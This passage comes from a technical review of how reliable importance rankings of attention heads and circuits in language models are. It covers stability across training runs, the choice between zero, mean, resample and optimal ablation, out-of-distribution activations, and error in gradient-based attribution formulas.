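The measure itself may cause part of this dip. Bali and colleagues found that heads within the same layer differed most from one another in the middle layers. A head is easy to match in another run when all the heads in its layer have similar patterns, but a head with a distinct pattern has a close match only if the other run learned that pattern too. Unlike Gurnee and colleagues, the team doesn't subtract a baseline for chance matches. The scores also fall sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens. Patterns have less room to differ in a short prompt, since the first token can only attend to itself.

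Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP blocks, but helped little in shallow models with MLP blocks. Adam is a standard method for adjusting weights during training, and AdamW also shrinks them slightly at every step. Perplexity hardly changed. The researchers tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help to determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. In models with at least four layers, the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from -0.03 to -0.96. (In two-layer models it can only be 1 or -1, because two points always lie on a line.) Since the researchers changed only the optimiser, we can be fairly confident that AdamW caused the improvement. Smaller weights are a plausible reason, but the experiment doesn't rule out others.

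The residual stream was more stable than the heads that feed into it. Bali and colleagues see this as a possible reason why retrained networks behave alike even though their heads differ. But they measured the stream with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale. A stability of 0.9 on this score can't be compared directly with 0.7 on the attention measure, so it's unclear how large the difference is.

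The researchers measured importance in only one analysis. They zero-ablated each head in one network per architecture and recorded the rise in perplexity on the 100 prompts. They then correlated this rise with the head's stability, separately for each layer. The correlations were small and noisy, but tended to become more negative with depth. The researchers conclude from this that unstable heads matter more in later layers, and suggest that the most critical parts of a model may be the hardest to replicate.

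The evidence is too weak to support that suggestion. Each correlation is based on 8 to 16 heads, so to be significant at the 5% level it has to be stronger than about 0.71 with 8 heads, or about 0.50 with 16. A negative correlation could also arise without any link between training seeds and importance. A head that resembles others in its layer is easy to match in another run, so it gets a high stability score, and removing it may also do little damage because similar heads perform the same function. The team also measured importance in only one network per architecture, so they didn't test whether a head and its match in another run rank equally high in importance.

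### The same algorithm in different heads

The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tested a simple case, attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In every size the heads appeared after around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation in their growth across all the runs. Their location was much less regular. In the smallest model they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others, so even a layer-by-layer comparison of two runs can miss heads that play the same role. Trott classified heads by their attention alone and didn't test what removing them would do.

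*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a single network can keep using the same algorithm while the heads that carry it out change. The study followed Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through many training checkpoints. Each head keeps its number from one checkpoint to the next, so it can be tracked directly. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4:6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which predicts the next item in a sequence such as weekdays, weakened late in training just as another head took over the role.

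The model's performance on IOI stayed steady despite these changes. Its circuit works in steps, with some heads detecting the repeated name and others passing this information to the name movers. At each checkpoint, the researchers selected the heads then filling each role and divided the effect of ablating them by the effect of ablating every head that could act at that step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output, and they stayed stable after the circuit had formed. Larger models used much the same algorithm, with small differences such as an extra type of head for detecting repeated names.

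Head 4:6 might well have dropped a long way in a ranking of this model's heads between 20 and 40 billion tokens, even though the algorithm hadn't changed. It is also uncertain whether a retrained network would use the same algorithm. Tigges and colleagues had one training run per model size, so their results cover training time and scale but not different random seeds. They warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Gurnee and colleagues cite experiments on toy models in which networks learned different algorithms for the same task.

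Rankings can also differ between runs when the algorithm and the roles are the same. In the two-layer transformer described above, some runs have one induction head and others have two. Removing a lone induction head does a lot of damage, but when two heads share the task, removing either one may do little damage, so both could rank low.

### Direct evidence on importance rankings

Few studies have compared importance rankings themselves across training runs. Some papers that report stability "across seeds", such as *CircuitSteer* (2026), vary only the sampling seed.

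The closest direct test is from Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. BERT is an early transformer that engineers train once on a large body of text and then fine-tune, i.e. train further on a specific task. The team fine-tuned it on nine language tasks with five seeds each. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed in the random start of the final, task-specific layer, so it makes sense to compare heads by number. They estimated the importance of head $h$ as

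$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the model's error on example $x$ and $\xi_h$ is a switch that multiplies the head's output, with 1 for on and 0 for off. They repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring heads and MLP blocks for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original performance.

The five runs agreed only weakly on which heads survived. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.32 across the tasks. If half of the heads survive, these values mean that two runs give the same result for a given head 58% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Such weak agreement is surprising because the runs started from the same weights, and fine-tuning changes a network much less than training from scratch does.

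The most important heads may not have changed, however. Prasanna and colleagues found that most heads had low scores at any stage of the pruning and that many could have been removed with about equal success. Small differences between heads with nearly equal scores could therefore determine which ones survived. Random selections of the same size mostly worked about as well as the chosen ones. A common core of heads and MLP blocks also survived under all five seeds. For most tasks this core held about 10% to 26% of the model's weights, but on average it scored only about 10 points lower than the full model. The study shows that the division between kept and removed heads is unstable, but it doesn't measure how much the ranking of the most important heads changes.

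A better test could use many existing networks. Van der Wal and colleagues describe several suites of repeated training runs besides their own PolyPythias, including the retrained BERT copies in MultiBERTs and the GPT-2 copies that Stanford researchers produced and Gurnee and colleagues used. Another team trained ten copies of the larger Llama-2-7B but did not release the checkpoints.

| Suite | Models | Training runs | Public |
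|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-base | 25 | Yes |
| Stanford GPT-2 copies | GPT-2 small and medium | 10 in total | Yes |
| PolyPythias | Pythia, 14 million to 410 million parameters | 50 in total | Yes |
| Llama-2 copies | Llama-2-7B | 10 | No |
| *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* | 2 to 12 layers, up to 124 million parameters | 1,210 in total | Yes |

A better test would ablate every head in several of these networks, pair heads across networks by function, and correlate the importance scores of the pairs. It would also repeat the ranking within each network on fresh test sentences. If two rankings of the same network correlate at 0.8, for instance, a correlation of 0.7 between networks would mean that retraining adds little instability. The models in all the public suites are small, so even a clear result might not hold for current models.

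Such a test also has to account for differences in behaviour, because networks that answer differently may well depend on different units. Van der Wal and colleagues compared how PolyPythias models of the same size answered multiple-choice science questions. Agreement between seeds settled at a kappa of about 0.5, which they call moderate. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters also had unusual accuracy and sudden jumps in training error.

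Importance rankings may be more stable across training runs in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differed between PolyPythias models trained with different seeds, at each stage of training. The models diverged sharply early on. The larger ones then slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. The paper compared only outputs, and networks with identical outputs could still have different importance rankings. For now, a developer who retrains a model has no good reason to assume that the old ranking still applies.

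## Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Even in a single trained network, an importance ranking can change depending on which values replace the ablated activations. Zero ablation removes a unit's average output and mean ablation keeps it, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for attention heads. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the network needs the unit's output at all, while mean ablation tests whether it needs that output to vary across inputs.

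### A linear example

Let a unit's activation $a$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the test examples. Suppose that replacing $a$ with $\tilde a$ changes the behaviour measure by $w(a-\tilde a)$, where $w$ is a fixed weight. If the replacement is a constant $c$, the expected squared change is

$$\mathbb E\big[w^2(a-c)^2\big] = w^2\big[\sigma^2 + (\mu-c)^2\big]$$

This gives $w^2(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$ for zero ablation and $w^2\sigma^2$ for mean ablation. Under resample ablation, the replacement $a'$ is independent of $a$ and has the same mean and variance, so the means cancel and the variances add:

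$$\mathbb E\big[w^2(a-a')^2\big] = 2w^2\sigma^2$$

Without the squares, increases and decreases would cancel, and every unit in this example would score zero under mean and resample ablation.

The table applies these formulas, with $w=1$, to a unit fixed at 5 and a unit that alternates between +2 and -2. It also covers several other replacement values.

| Method | Replacement value | Expected squared change | Fixed at 5 | Alternating ±2 |
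|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | $\mu^2+\sigma^2$ | 25 | 4 |
| Mean ablation | $\mu$ | $\sigma^2$ | 0 | 4 |
| Mean of a small sample | Average over $n$ random inputs | $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$ | 0 | $4(1+1/n)$ |
| Resample ablation | Value on a random input | $2\sigma^2$ | 0 | 8 |
| Activation patching | Value on a chosen contrasting input | $2\sigma^2(1-r)$ | 0 | $8(1-r)$ |
| Added noise | $a$ plus noise of variance $\tau^2$ | $\tau^2$ | $\tau^2$ | $\tau^2$ |
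| Peak ablation | The most common value, $p$ | $\sigma^2+(\mu-p)^2$ | 0 | 8 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | $\sigma^2$ | 0 | 4 |

In the activation patching row, $r$ is the correlation between the unit's activations on the paired inputs. The formula assumes that the two sets of activations have the same mean and variance.

The fixed unit ranks far above the alternating one under zero ablation but below it under mean ablation. If zero ablation were only a stronger version of mean ablation, the order would stay the same. Both rankings are correct. Deleting the fixed unit without replacing it does the damage that zero ablation measures. Adding the constant 5 to the next layer compensates fully for the deletion, as mean ablation predicts.

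### Why mean and resample ablation disagree

The resample score in this example is always twice the mean-ablation score, so the two methods rank linear units identically. Any disagreement in a real network must come from nonlinear effects, dependence between units, or the choice of reference set.

If later layers respond only to the absolute value of the alternating unit's activation, resampling changes nothing, because +2 and -2 have the same effect. Mean ablation, however, inserts 0, a value the unit never takes, and removes the signal on every input.

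A unit's weight can also depend on the values of other units. Suppose unit P alternates between +1 and -1 and has a weight of 1 on every input. Unit Q alternates between +2 and -2 with a weight of 1.1 on a quarter of the inputs, and its value and weight are both 0 on the rest. Mean ablation ranks Q above P, with scores of 1.21 and 1. Resampling reverses the order, giving P a score of 2 and Q a score of 1.51, because replacing Q's value has no effect on the three quarters of inputs where its weight is 0.

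Dependence between units also matters when a researcher ablates several at once. If two units always cancel each other out, replacing both with their means doesn't change the output, and neither does resampling both from the same input. Resampling them from different inputs breaks the cancellation and changes the output.

The reference set determines which information an ablation removes. A unit that signals that the next word should be a name is active on every IOI sentence, so replacing its activation with its average over IOI sentences preserves the signal, while using its average over ordinary text removes most of it. Guo and colleagues measured a related effect on factual recall in GPT-2 small, scoring each group of units by its squared effect on the logit difference. When they took the replacement activations from IOI sentences instead of similar factual prompts, the score of layer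 9's attention heads rose from 0.044 to 0.083. The score of the first MLP block hardly changed, from 0.181 to 0.196.

The same experiments show that real networks can differ greatly from the linear example, in which mean ablation never does more damage than zero ablation. For layer 9's attention heads, mean ablation did three times as much damage as zero ablation, with a score of 0.027 against 0.009. For the first MLP block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, swapping in activations from other prompts did 5.37 times the damage of zero ablation, although the linear formulas imply a ratio of at most two. The formulas explain what each method tends to measure, but they can't convert one method's scores into another's.

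### Retesting the IOI circuit

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed how much these choices matter for a whole circuit. They compared seven earlier studies of circuits and related mechanisms and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit, whose original faithfulness score was 87%.

Wang and colleagues had computed that score with mean ablation, taking averages over sentences that contain three different names. Faithfulness fell when Miller and colleagues instead inserted activations from single sentences of this kind. It also fell when they ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies and ablated at every position.

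Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Ablating a connection changes a head's output only for one later component, so it disturbs fewer routes through the network. When connections were ablated and the circuit's token positions were respected, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its connections and token positions, so this is the closest test of their hypothesis.

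Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. The linear example suggests that this happens because an average over $n$ random sentences differs by chance from the exact mean, which multiplies the expected squared change by $1+1/n$. With one sentence, mean ablation is the same as resampling. With seven, roughly the number that Wang and colleagues used for each sentence template, the expected squared change is still 14% larger than with the exact mean. The factor is the same for every linear unit, so a small reference set can lower a circuit's faithfulness without changing the expected ranking.

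Mean and resample ablation differed more sharply on a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, this removed the information about the athlete, and about 33% of the model's answers were right, as with random guessing. When they resample-ablated it, none were right, because every replacement came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and so supplied false information.

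They also examined a tiny transformer whose true circuit is known because other researchers compiled it from a written program. The program reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection in the transformer carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that method. It doesn't count under resample ablation, which leaves the information intact. An earlier study had compared the results of three resampling-based search algorithms with the zero-ablation circuit, and none had recovered it fully. When the comparison used the resample-ablation circuit instead, versions of all three algorithms that ablate connections matched it perfectly. Even a perfect search can therefore look flawed if it is judged against a circuit defined by another kind of ablation.

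### Optimal and peak ablation

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the unit carried about the input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement makes the network treat the input as a different one, as in the sports example, or when it conflicts with the other activations and confuses later layers. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the activation of unit $u$ with the constant that does the least damage:

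$$a_u^* = \arg\min_{c}\ \mathbb E_x\Big[\mathcal L\big(M(x;\ a_u \leftarrow c),\ M(x)\big)\Big]$$

$M(x)$ is the network's normal prediction, and $\mathcal L$ measures how far the ablated prediction differs from it. There is no formula for $a_u^*$, so Li and Janson set the constant to the mean and then improve it by gradient descent.

Optimal ablation does the least damage possible for a replacement that is independent of the input. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it might produce, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best constant. The proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not activation patching, because the contrasting input it takes values from usually shares most of its words with the original and can leak useful information.

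If damage is measured by squared error, the optimal constant in the linear example is the mean. In GPT-2 small, however, optimal and mean ablation give very different scores. For the median component on IOI, the optimal-ablation score was 33.0% of the score under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute the entire excess over the optimal-ablation score to spoofing.

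Optimal ablation could also make a unit look less important than it is, if the chosen constant activates a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely in complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. Wang and colleagues found backup heads on this same task, which weakens that argument.

The ablation method also affects how good the hand-built IOI circuit looks. Under optimal ablation, Li and Janson's best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the hand-built one. Under the other methods, they found smaller circuits with about 85% lower loss than the hand-built one.

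Another way to corrupt a network is to add random noise. Causal tracing, a method for locating stored facts, adds noise to the vectors of the words that name the subject, then restores one part of the network at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with resampling, and Miller and colleagues cite them for the warning that noise can push a network far from its normal activations. According to Li and Janson, Zhang and Nanda recommend using contrasting inputs instead of noise. The strength of the noise can also affect the result.

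Li and Janson replaced the noise in causal tracing with an optimised constant and tested both versions on GPT-2 XL. At the last token, restoring the best block of five attention layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and 20.2% with noise. Restoring a group of middle layers that seem to matter little recovered 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant separates important from unimportant layers more sharply, but that doesn't necessarily make its results more accurate.

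Peak ablation uses a constant that is easier to compute. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the bin with the most activations. They suggest that a neuron stays at a default value, usually near zero, when the input contains nothing it responds to, and that inserting this value adds the least noise. If a neuron has two common values, its mean may lie between them, at a value it rarely takes. In the linear example no constant does better than the mean, so any advantage of peak ablation must come from nonlinear effects.

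Pochinkov and colleagues removed randomly chosen neurons from the attention layers of four models. With half of the attention neurons removed, the next-word accuracy of Mistral 7B fell from 60.1% to 51.3% under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation. Replacing activations with those from random or machine-generated text lowered it to between 18% and 27%. Peak ablation did not always preserve the most accuracy. In an image model, peak, mean and zero ablation did about equally well. With 90% of the neurons removed from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, accuracy was 11.2% under zero ablation and 6.4% under peak ablation. Because the neurons were chosen at random, the experiment compares how much damage each method does but doesn't show whether the methods would rank the neurons differently.

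### Comparing whole rankings

Li and Janson scored GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks on IOI under six methods. One was activation patching, using contrasting sentences with different names, and they correlated its whole ranking with each of the other five.

| Method | Rank correlation with activation patching |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0.590 |
| Mean ablation | 0.825 |
| Resample ablation | 0.828 |
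| Mean over the contrasting sentences | 0.833 |
| Optimal ablation | 0.907 |

As expected from the linear example, zero ablation stands out because it alone counts a unit's constant output. Mean and resample ablation agree with patching almost equally well. Li and Janson count the result for optimal ablation in its favour, since a well-chosen contrasting input also limits spoofing. However, agreement with patching doesn't prove that either ranking is right. We can also infer little from these figures about how well the other methods agree with one another. The correlation between the zero and mean rankings could mathematically be anything from 0.03 to 0.94.

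In a smaller comparison, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the first MLP block ranked first both when they swapped in activations from similar prompts and under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, it ranked ninth in the main comparison but first in a later check in the same paper, so it isn't clear how much the methods disagree.

Other studies from 2026 select units once and then test whether removing them does similar damage with another replacement value, which is an easier test than ranking the units again. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the same five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school maths problems by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation. That difference is smaller than the variation between samples of the problems. Li and Subramani selected circuits with attribution methods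 and removed them by zero ablation, and their conclusions also held under mean ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does recompute a ranking under four replacement values, but the ranking is designed to find backup units.

An error in the code can affect a ranking more than the choice of replacement value. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a correct and a faulty ablation of the same heads in the same model on a copying task. The faulty version changes the activation at the wrong point in the layer. The two versions' importance scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.110, and their top five heads did not overlap. The faulty version came from existing code that nobody had audited, so similar errors may well affect some published rankings.

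### Activations outside the normal range

All these methods can put a network into a state that no real input produces, and its behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid when researchers replace the activations of individual neurons. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first neuron's value from the point $(r,0)$ and the second's from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which lies outside the disc, about $1.41r$ from the centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the axes.

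The team also measured the problem in trained networks, using three common interventions. The first adds the average difference between two groups of activations. The second rebuilds activations from a limited set of learned features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions in the activations carry a chosen variable and swaps values along them. All three produced activations that differed from normal ones by more than normal ones differ from each other. They did not measure zero or mean ablation.

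Grant and colleagues used a toy network to show how such a difference can mislead. They added the average difference between classes A and B to examples of class B, and the network classified them as A, as intended. But for one of the two examples, the whole effect came from a neuron that was inactive on every normal input, so the experiment appeared to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses.

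Some unusual activations are harmless. If $h$ is a normal activation, $v$ the unusual part that an intervention adds, and $W$ the next weight matrix, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ whenever $Wv=0$, so the next layer's computation doesn't change. Li and Janson add that the neurons in a layer are so closely related that almost any replacement creates a combination that no input would produce. A rule against unusual states would therefore forbid nearly all ablation. It would also miss some errors, because a normal activation taken from another input can still give the network wrong information about the current one.

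One proposed remedy, from Grant and colleagues, is a penalty that keeps the altered activations close to normal ones that represent the same values. On synthetic data, it cut the distance between the altered and normal distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. But the penalty works by training the intervention, so it can't help with a fixed replacement such as zero. Another remedy is to train the network with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, so that the network learns to treat zero as a sign of missing information. Li and Janson point out that this produces a different network, probably with more redundancy.

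Guo and colleagues take replacement activations from prompts with a similar logit difference and similar contributions from each layer, and distrust any score above 1. This check revealed a failure on a task where the model must continue a repeated sequence. The model had given one correct word a probability of 81%, but ranked it 3,408th after they swapped the output of the first MLP block. Such a large drop suggests general damage more than the loss of one piece of information.

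The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the average ordinary activation is above 2. This distance accounts for how much activations ordinarily vary in each direction. Taken literally, the threshold is far too low for large components. If a component outputs 768 normally distributed numbers, even its ordinary activations have an average distance of about 28.

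Distance from normal activations may be the wrong thing to check. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to interventions. Liu and Chen then tested whether distance measures could identify interventions that produced the expected answer only because of a planted pathway. Two standard measures scored no higher than 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one task they scored below 0.5 for every model, so the misleading interventions tended to produce activations closer to normal than the genuine ones did. A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, scored between 0.32 and 0.82.

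Their own test forces neurons in the layers after the intervention back into the range they occupy in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. A refined version did better in most of these cases.

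The test gave mostly reassuring results on models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from DAS. They tested patching and DAS, not zero or mean ablation of single units, so these percentages don't measure how often unusual activations distort an importance ranking.

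## Sampling error and the choice of scoring formula

Even with the network and the replacement value fixed, an importance ranking is only an estimate. In the statistical framing of Méloux and colleagues, patching unit $u$ has some effect $S_i(u)$ on each example $i$. The researcher wants the average effect $\mu_u$ over all examples of a behaviour, such as every possible IOI sentence, but can only average over the $N$ examples in a dataset. If the effect has standard deviation $\sigma_u$ across examples, this average typically misses $\mu_u$ by about $\sigma_u/\sqrt N$. Selecting only the units above a cut-off can amplify this error.

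Most researchers also estimate the effects $S_i(u)$ with a formula instead of measuring them, which adds a second kind of error. An exact measurement takes two runs of the network for each connection on each example. Measuring all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences would take about 65 million runs.

### Three gradient formulas

Edge attribution patching (EAP) assumes that behaviour changes at a constant rate as an activation moves to its replacement value:

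$$S_i(u) \approx (a_u - \tilde a_u)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial B(x_i)}{\partial a_u}$$

The formula scores a unit by multiplying the difference between its normal activation and the replacement by the gradient of the behaviour measure, computed on the normal input. For a connection between two units, it multiplies the change in the first unit's output by the gradient at the second unit's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give every score for an example, so 1,000 sentences take 3,000 passes.

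The assumption of a constant rate is wrong wherever the network is nonlinear. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true change as a series, with $\delta = \tilde a_u - a_u$:

$$B(a_u+\delta) - B(a_u) = g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. EAP keeps only the first term. When the second term is about as large as the first, the estimate can have the wrong size or the wrong sign. Most of this error comes from later layers. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron being patched, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang therefore compute the second term for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version of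 this method that splits the change into five steps cut the error by up to 82%.

EAP can also miss an important unit completely. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 on the normal input and 0 on the contrasting one, and the behaviour measure rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. Patching the activation from 3 to 0 lowers the measure by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the unit a score of 0. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls this saturation.

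EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces the problem by averaging gradients along a path. It moves the input in $K$ equal steps from the contrasting input $x^0$ to the normal input $x^K$. For a single activation $a$, the score is

$$I_{IG}(a) = (a^K - a^0)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial B(x^k)}{\partial a}$$

where $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$. In the saturation example, if the activation moves at a steady rate, the gradient is 1 over a third of the path. The score is $3 \times 1/3 = 1$, which is correct. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this method has the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for methods that find circuits.

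Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out a flaw in the average. It gives every step the same weight, although the activation may move a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. They use conductance instead, which multiplies each gradient by the activation's actual movement during that step:

$$I_{cond}(a) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial B(x^k)}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

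Their counterexample to integrated gradients has two units whose contributions to the behaviour add together. The input moves in three equal stages. Unit A's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while its gradient is 1, then 0, then 1. Unit B's activation rises by 1 in each stage, and its gradient is always 1/3.

| Method | Unit A | Unit B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.67 | 1.00 | B |
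| EAP | 1.67 | 1.00 | A |
| EAP-IG | 1.11 | 1.00 | A |
| Conductance | 0.67 | 1.00 | B |

Unit A moves most when its movement has no effect. EAP multiplies A's whole movement of 5/3 by the gradient at one end of the path, which is 1, and EAP-IG multiplies it by the average gradient, which is 2/3. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which doesn't affect their order.) Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks units correctly when their contributions add together, because it sums the gradient times the movement over many small steps, and this sum equals the total change in the unit's contribution.

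The proof doesn't cover units that interact, and for these a more sophisticated formula can be further from the exact ranking than a simpler one. Suppose that the behaviour is $B = a_1a_2 + 0.75\,a_3$ and that all three activations rise steadily from 0 to 1. Patching $a_1$ or $a_2$ back to 0 lowers $B$ by 1, while patching $a_3$ lowers it by 0.75. Conductance and EAP-IG split the credit for the product, giving 0.5 to each of the first two units, so they rank $a_3$ first. Plain EAP gets all three scores exactly right.

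### How much effects vary between inputs

Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual inputs from two tasks, IOI and greater-than. In greater-than, the model reads a sentence like "The siege lasted from the year 1341 to the year 13" and should continue with a number above 41. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was typically about half the mean (a coefficient of variation of 0.5). With EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

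These figures are for single inputs, and averaging over 1,000 independent inputs would reduce even a coefficient of variation of 1 to about 0.03. According to Goldwasser and Hooker's formula, separating two connections with average scores of 1.0 and 0.9 takes about 190 examples if both standard deviations are 0.5, and about 770 if both are 1.

EAP's scores generally had smaller means and standard deviations than the exact effects, but the means shrank proportionally more. Saturation could explain this, since it pulls scores towards zero. This still harms a ranking, because the gaps between connections can shrink more than the variation that obscures them.

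Scores can vary between inputs without changing the order of the connections. Wu and colleagues note that if a set of connections cuts across every route to the output, their conductance scores add up to the total change in behaviour. A sentence that changes the behaviour twice as much must therefore have twice the total score. If every score doubled, each connection's score would vary a lot between sentences, but the ranking would stay the same. In their experiments, the scores of the top connections grew more than the rest, which should also help preserve the top of the ranking. Sentences that followed the same template usually had highly similar circuits, though different templates often produced different circuits.

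### Circuits from resampled data

Méloux and colleagues repeated the EAP-IG search on altered datasets to see how these variations affect whole circuits. They used 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by drawing examples with replacement from the original data, as well as newly generated data and paraphrased prompts. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

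| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New data | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
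| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The averages are not quite comparable, because the team did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. On the five combinations that all three columns share, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect scores for GPT-2 small also mean little, because its agreement circuit had only one connection.

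Surprisingly, bootstrap datasets produced less overlap than new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is robust to rewording. But an average over a bootstrap dataset varies about as much as an average over a fresh dataset of the same size, so resampling alone should lower the overlap about equally in both. Some other difference, perhaps in dataset size, probably contributed. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap experiment but only 15% with new data. The table therefore can't show that rewording the prompts matters less than resampling them.

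Poor circuits also complicate the paper's conclusion that circuits are less stable in the larger Llama models. The Llama circuits from bootstrap data disagreed with the full model on 66% to 80% of inputs for IOI and subject-verb agreement, compared with about 10% for GPT-2 small. Many of the Llama circuits were tiny, and one IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had only seven connections. If two circuits of that size differ in just one connection, their Jaccard index is 0.75. The cut-off may have left out too much of the mechanism in these models, in which case the low overlap is weak evidence of how stable larger, working circuits would be.

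In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between pairs sometimes clustered around several values. The search may be alternating between distinct circuits that each satisfy the scoring rule. Méloux and colleagues say their data can't rule out another explanation, that a few connections near the cut-off keep entering and leaving the circuit.

Of the eight combinations, only GPT-2 small's single-connection circuit passes the 0.8 threshold that Méloux and colleagues suggest for bootstrap samples. They recommend using at least 100 bootstrap datasets and publishing a warning with any circuit that fails. They say a principled threshold would require wider discussion among researchers. They also acknowledge that the index counts all connections equally, so a circuit could fail even if its strongest connections never change. A fixed threshold is also stricter for small circuits. A circuit with eight connections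 fails if one is typically replaced between versions, while a circuit with 100 can have 11 replaced and still pass.

The circuit experiments cover only EAP and related methods, and the exact measurements cover only GPT-2 small on two tasks. All three tasks tested follow simple linguistic or numerical rules, so instability might differ in open-ended writing or reasoning.

### Changing the formula or its settings

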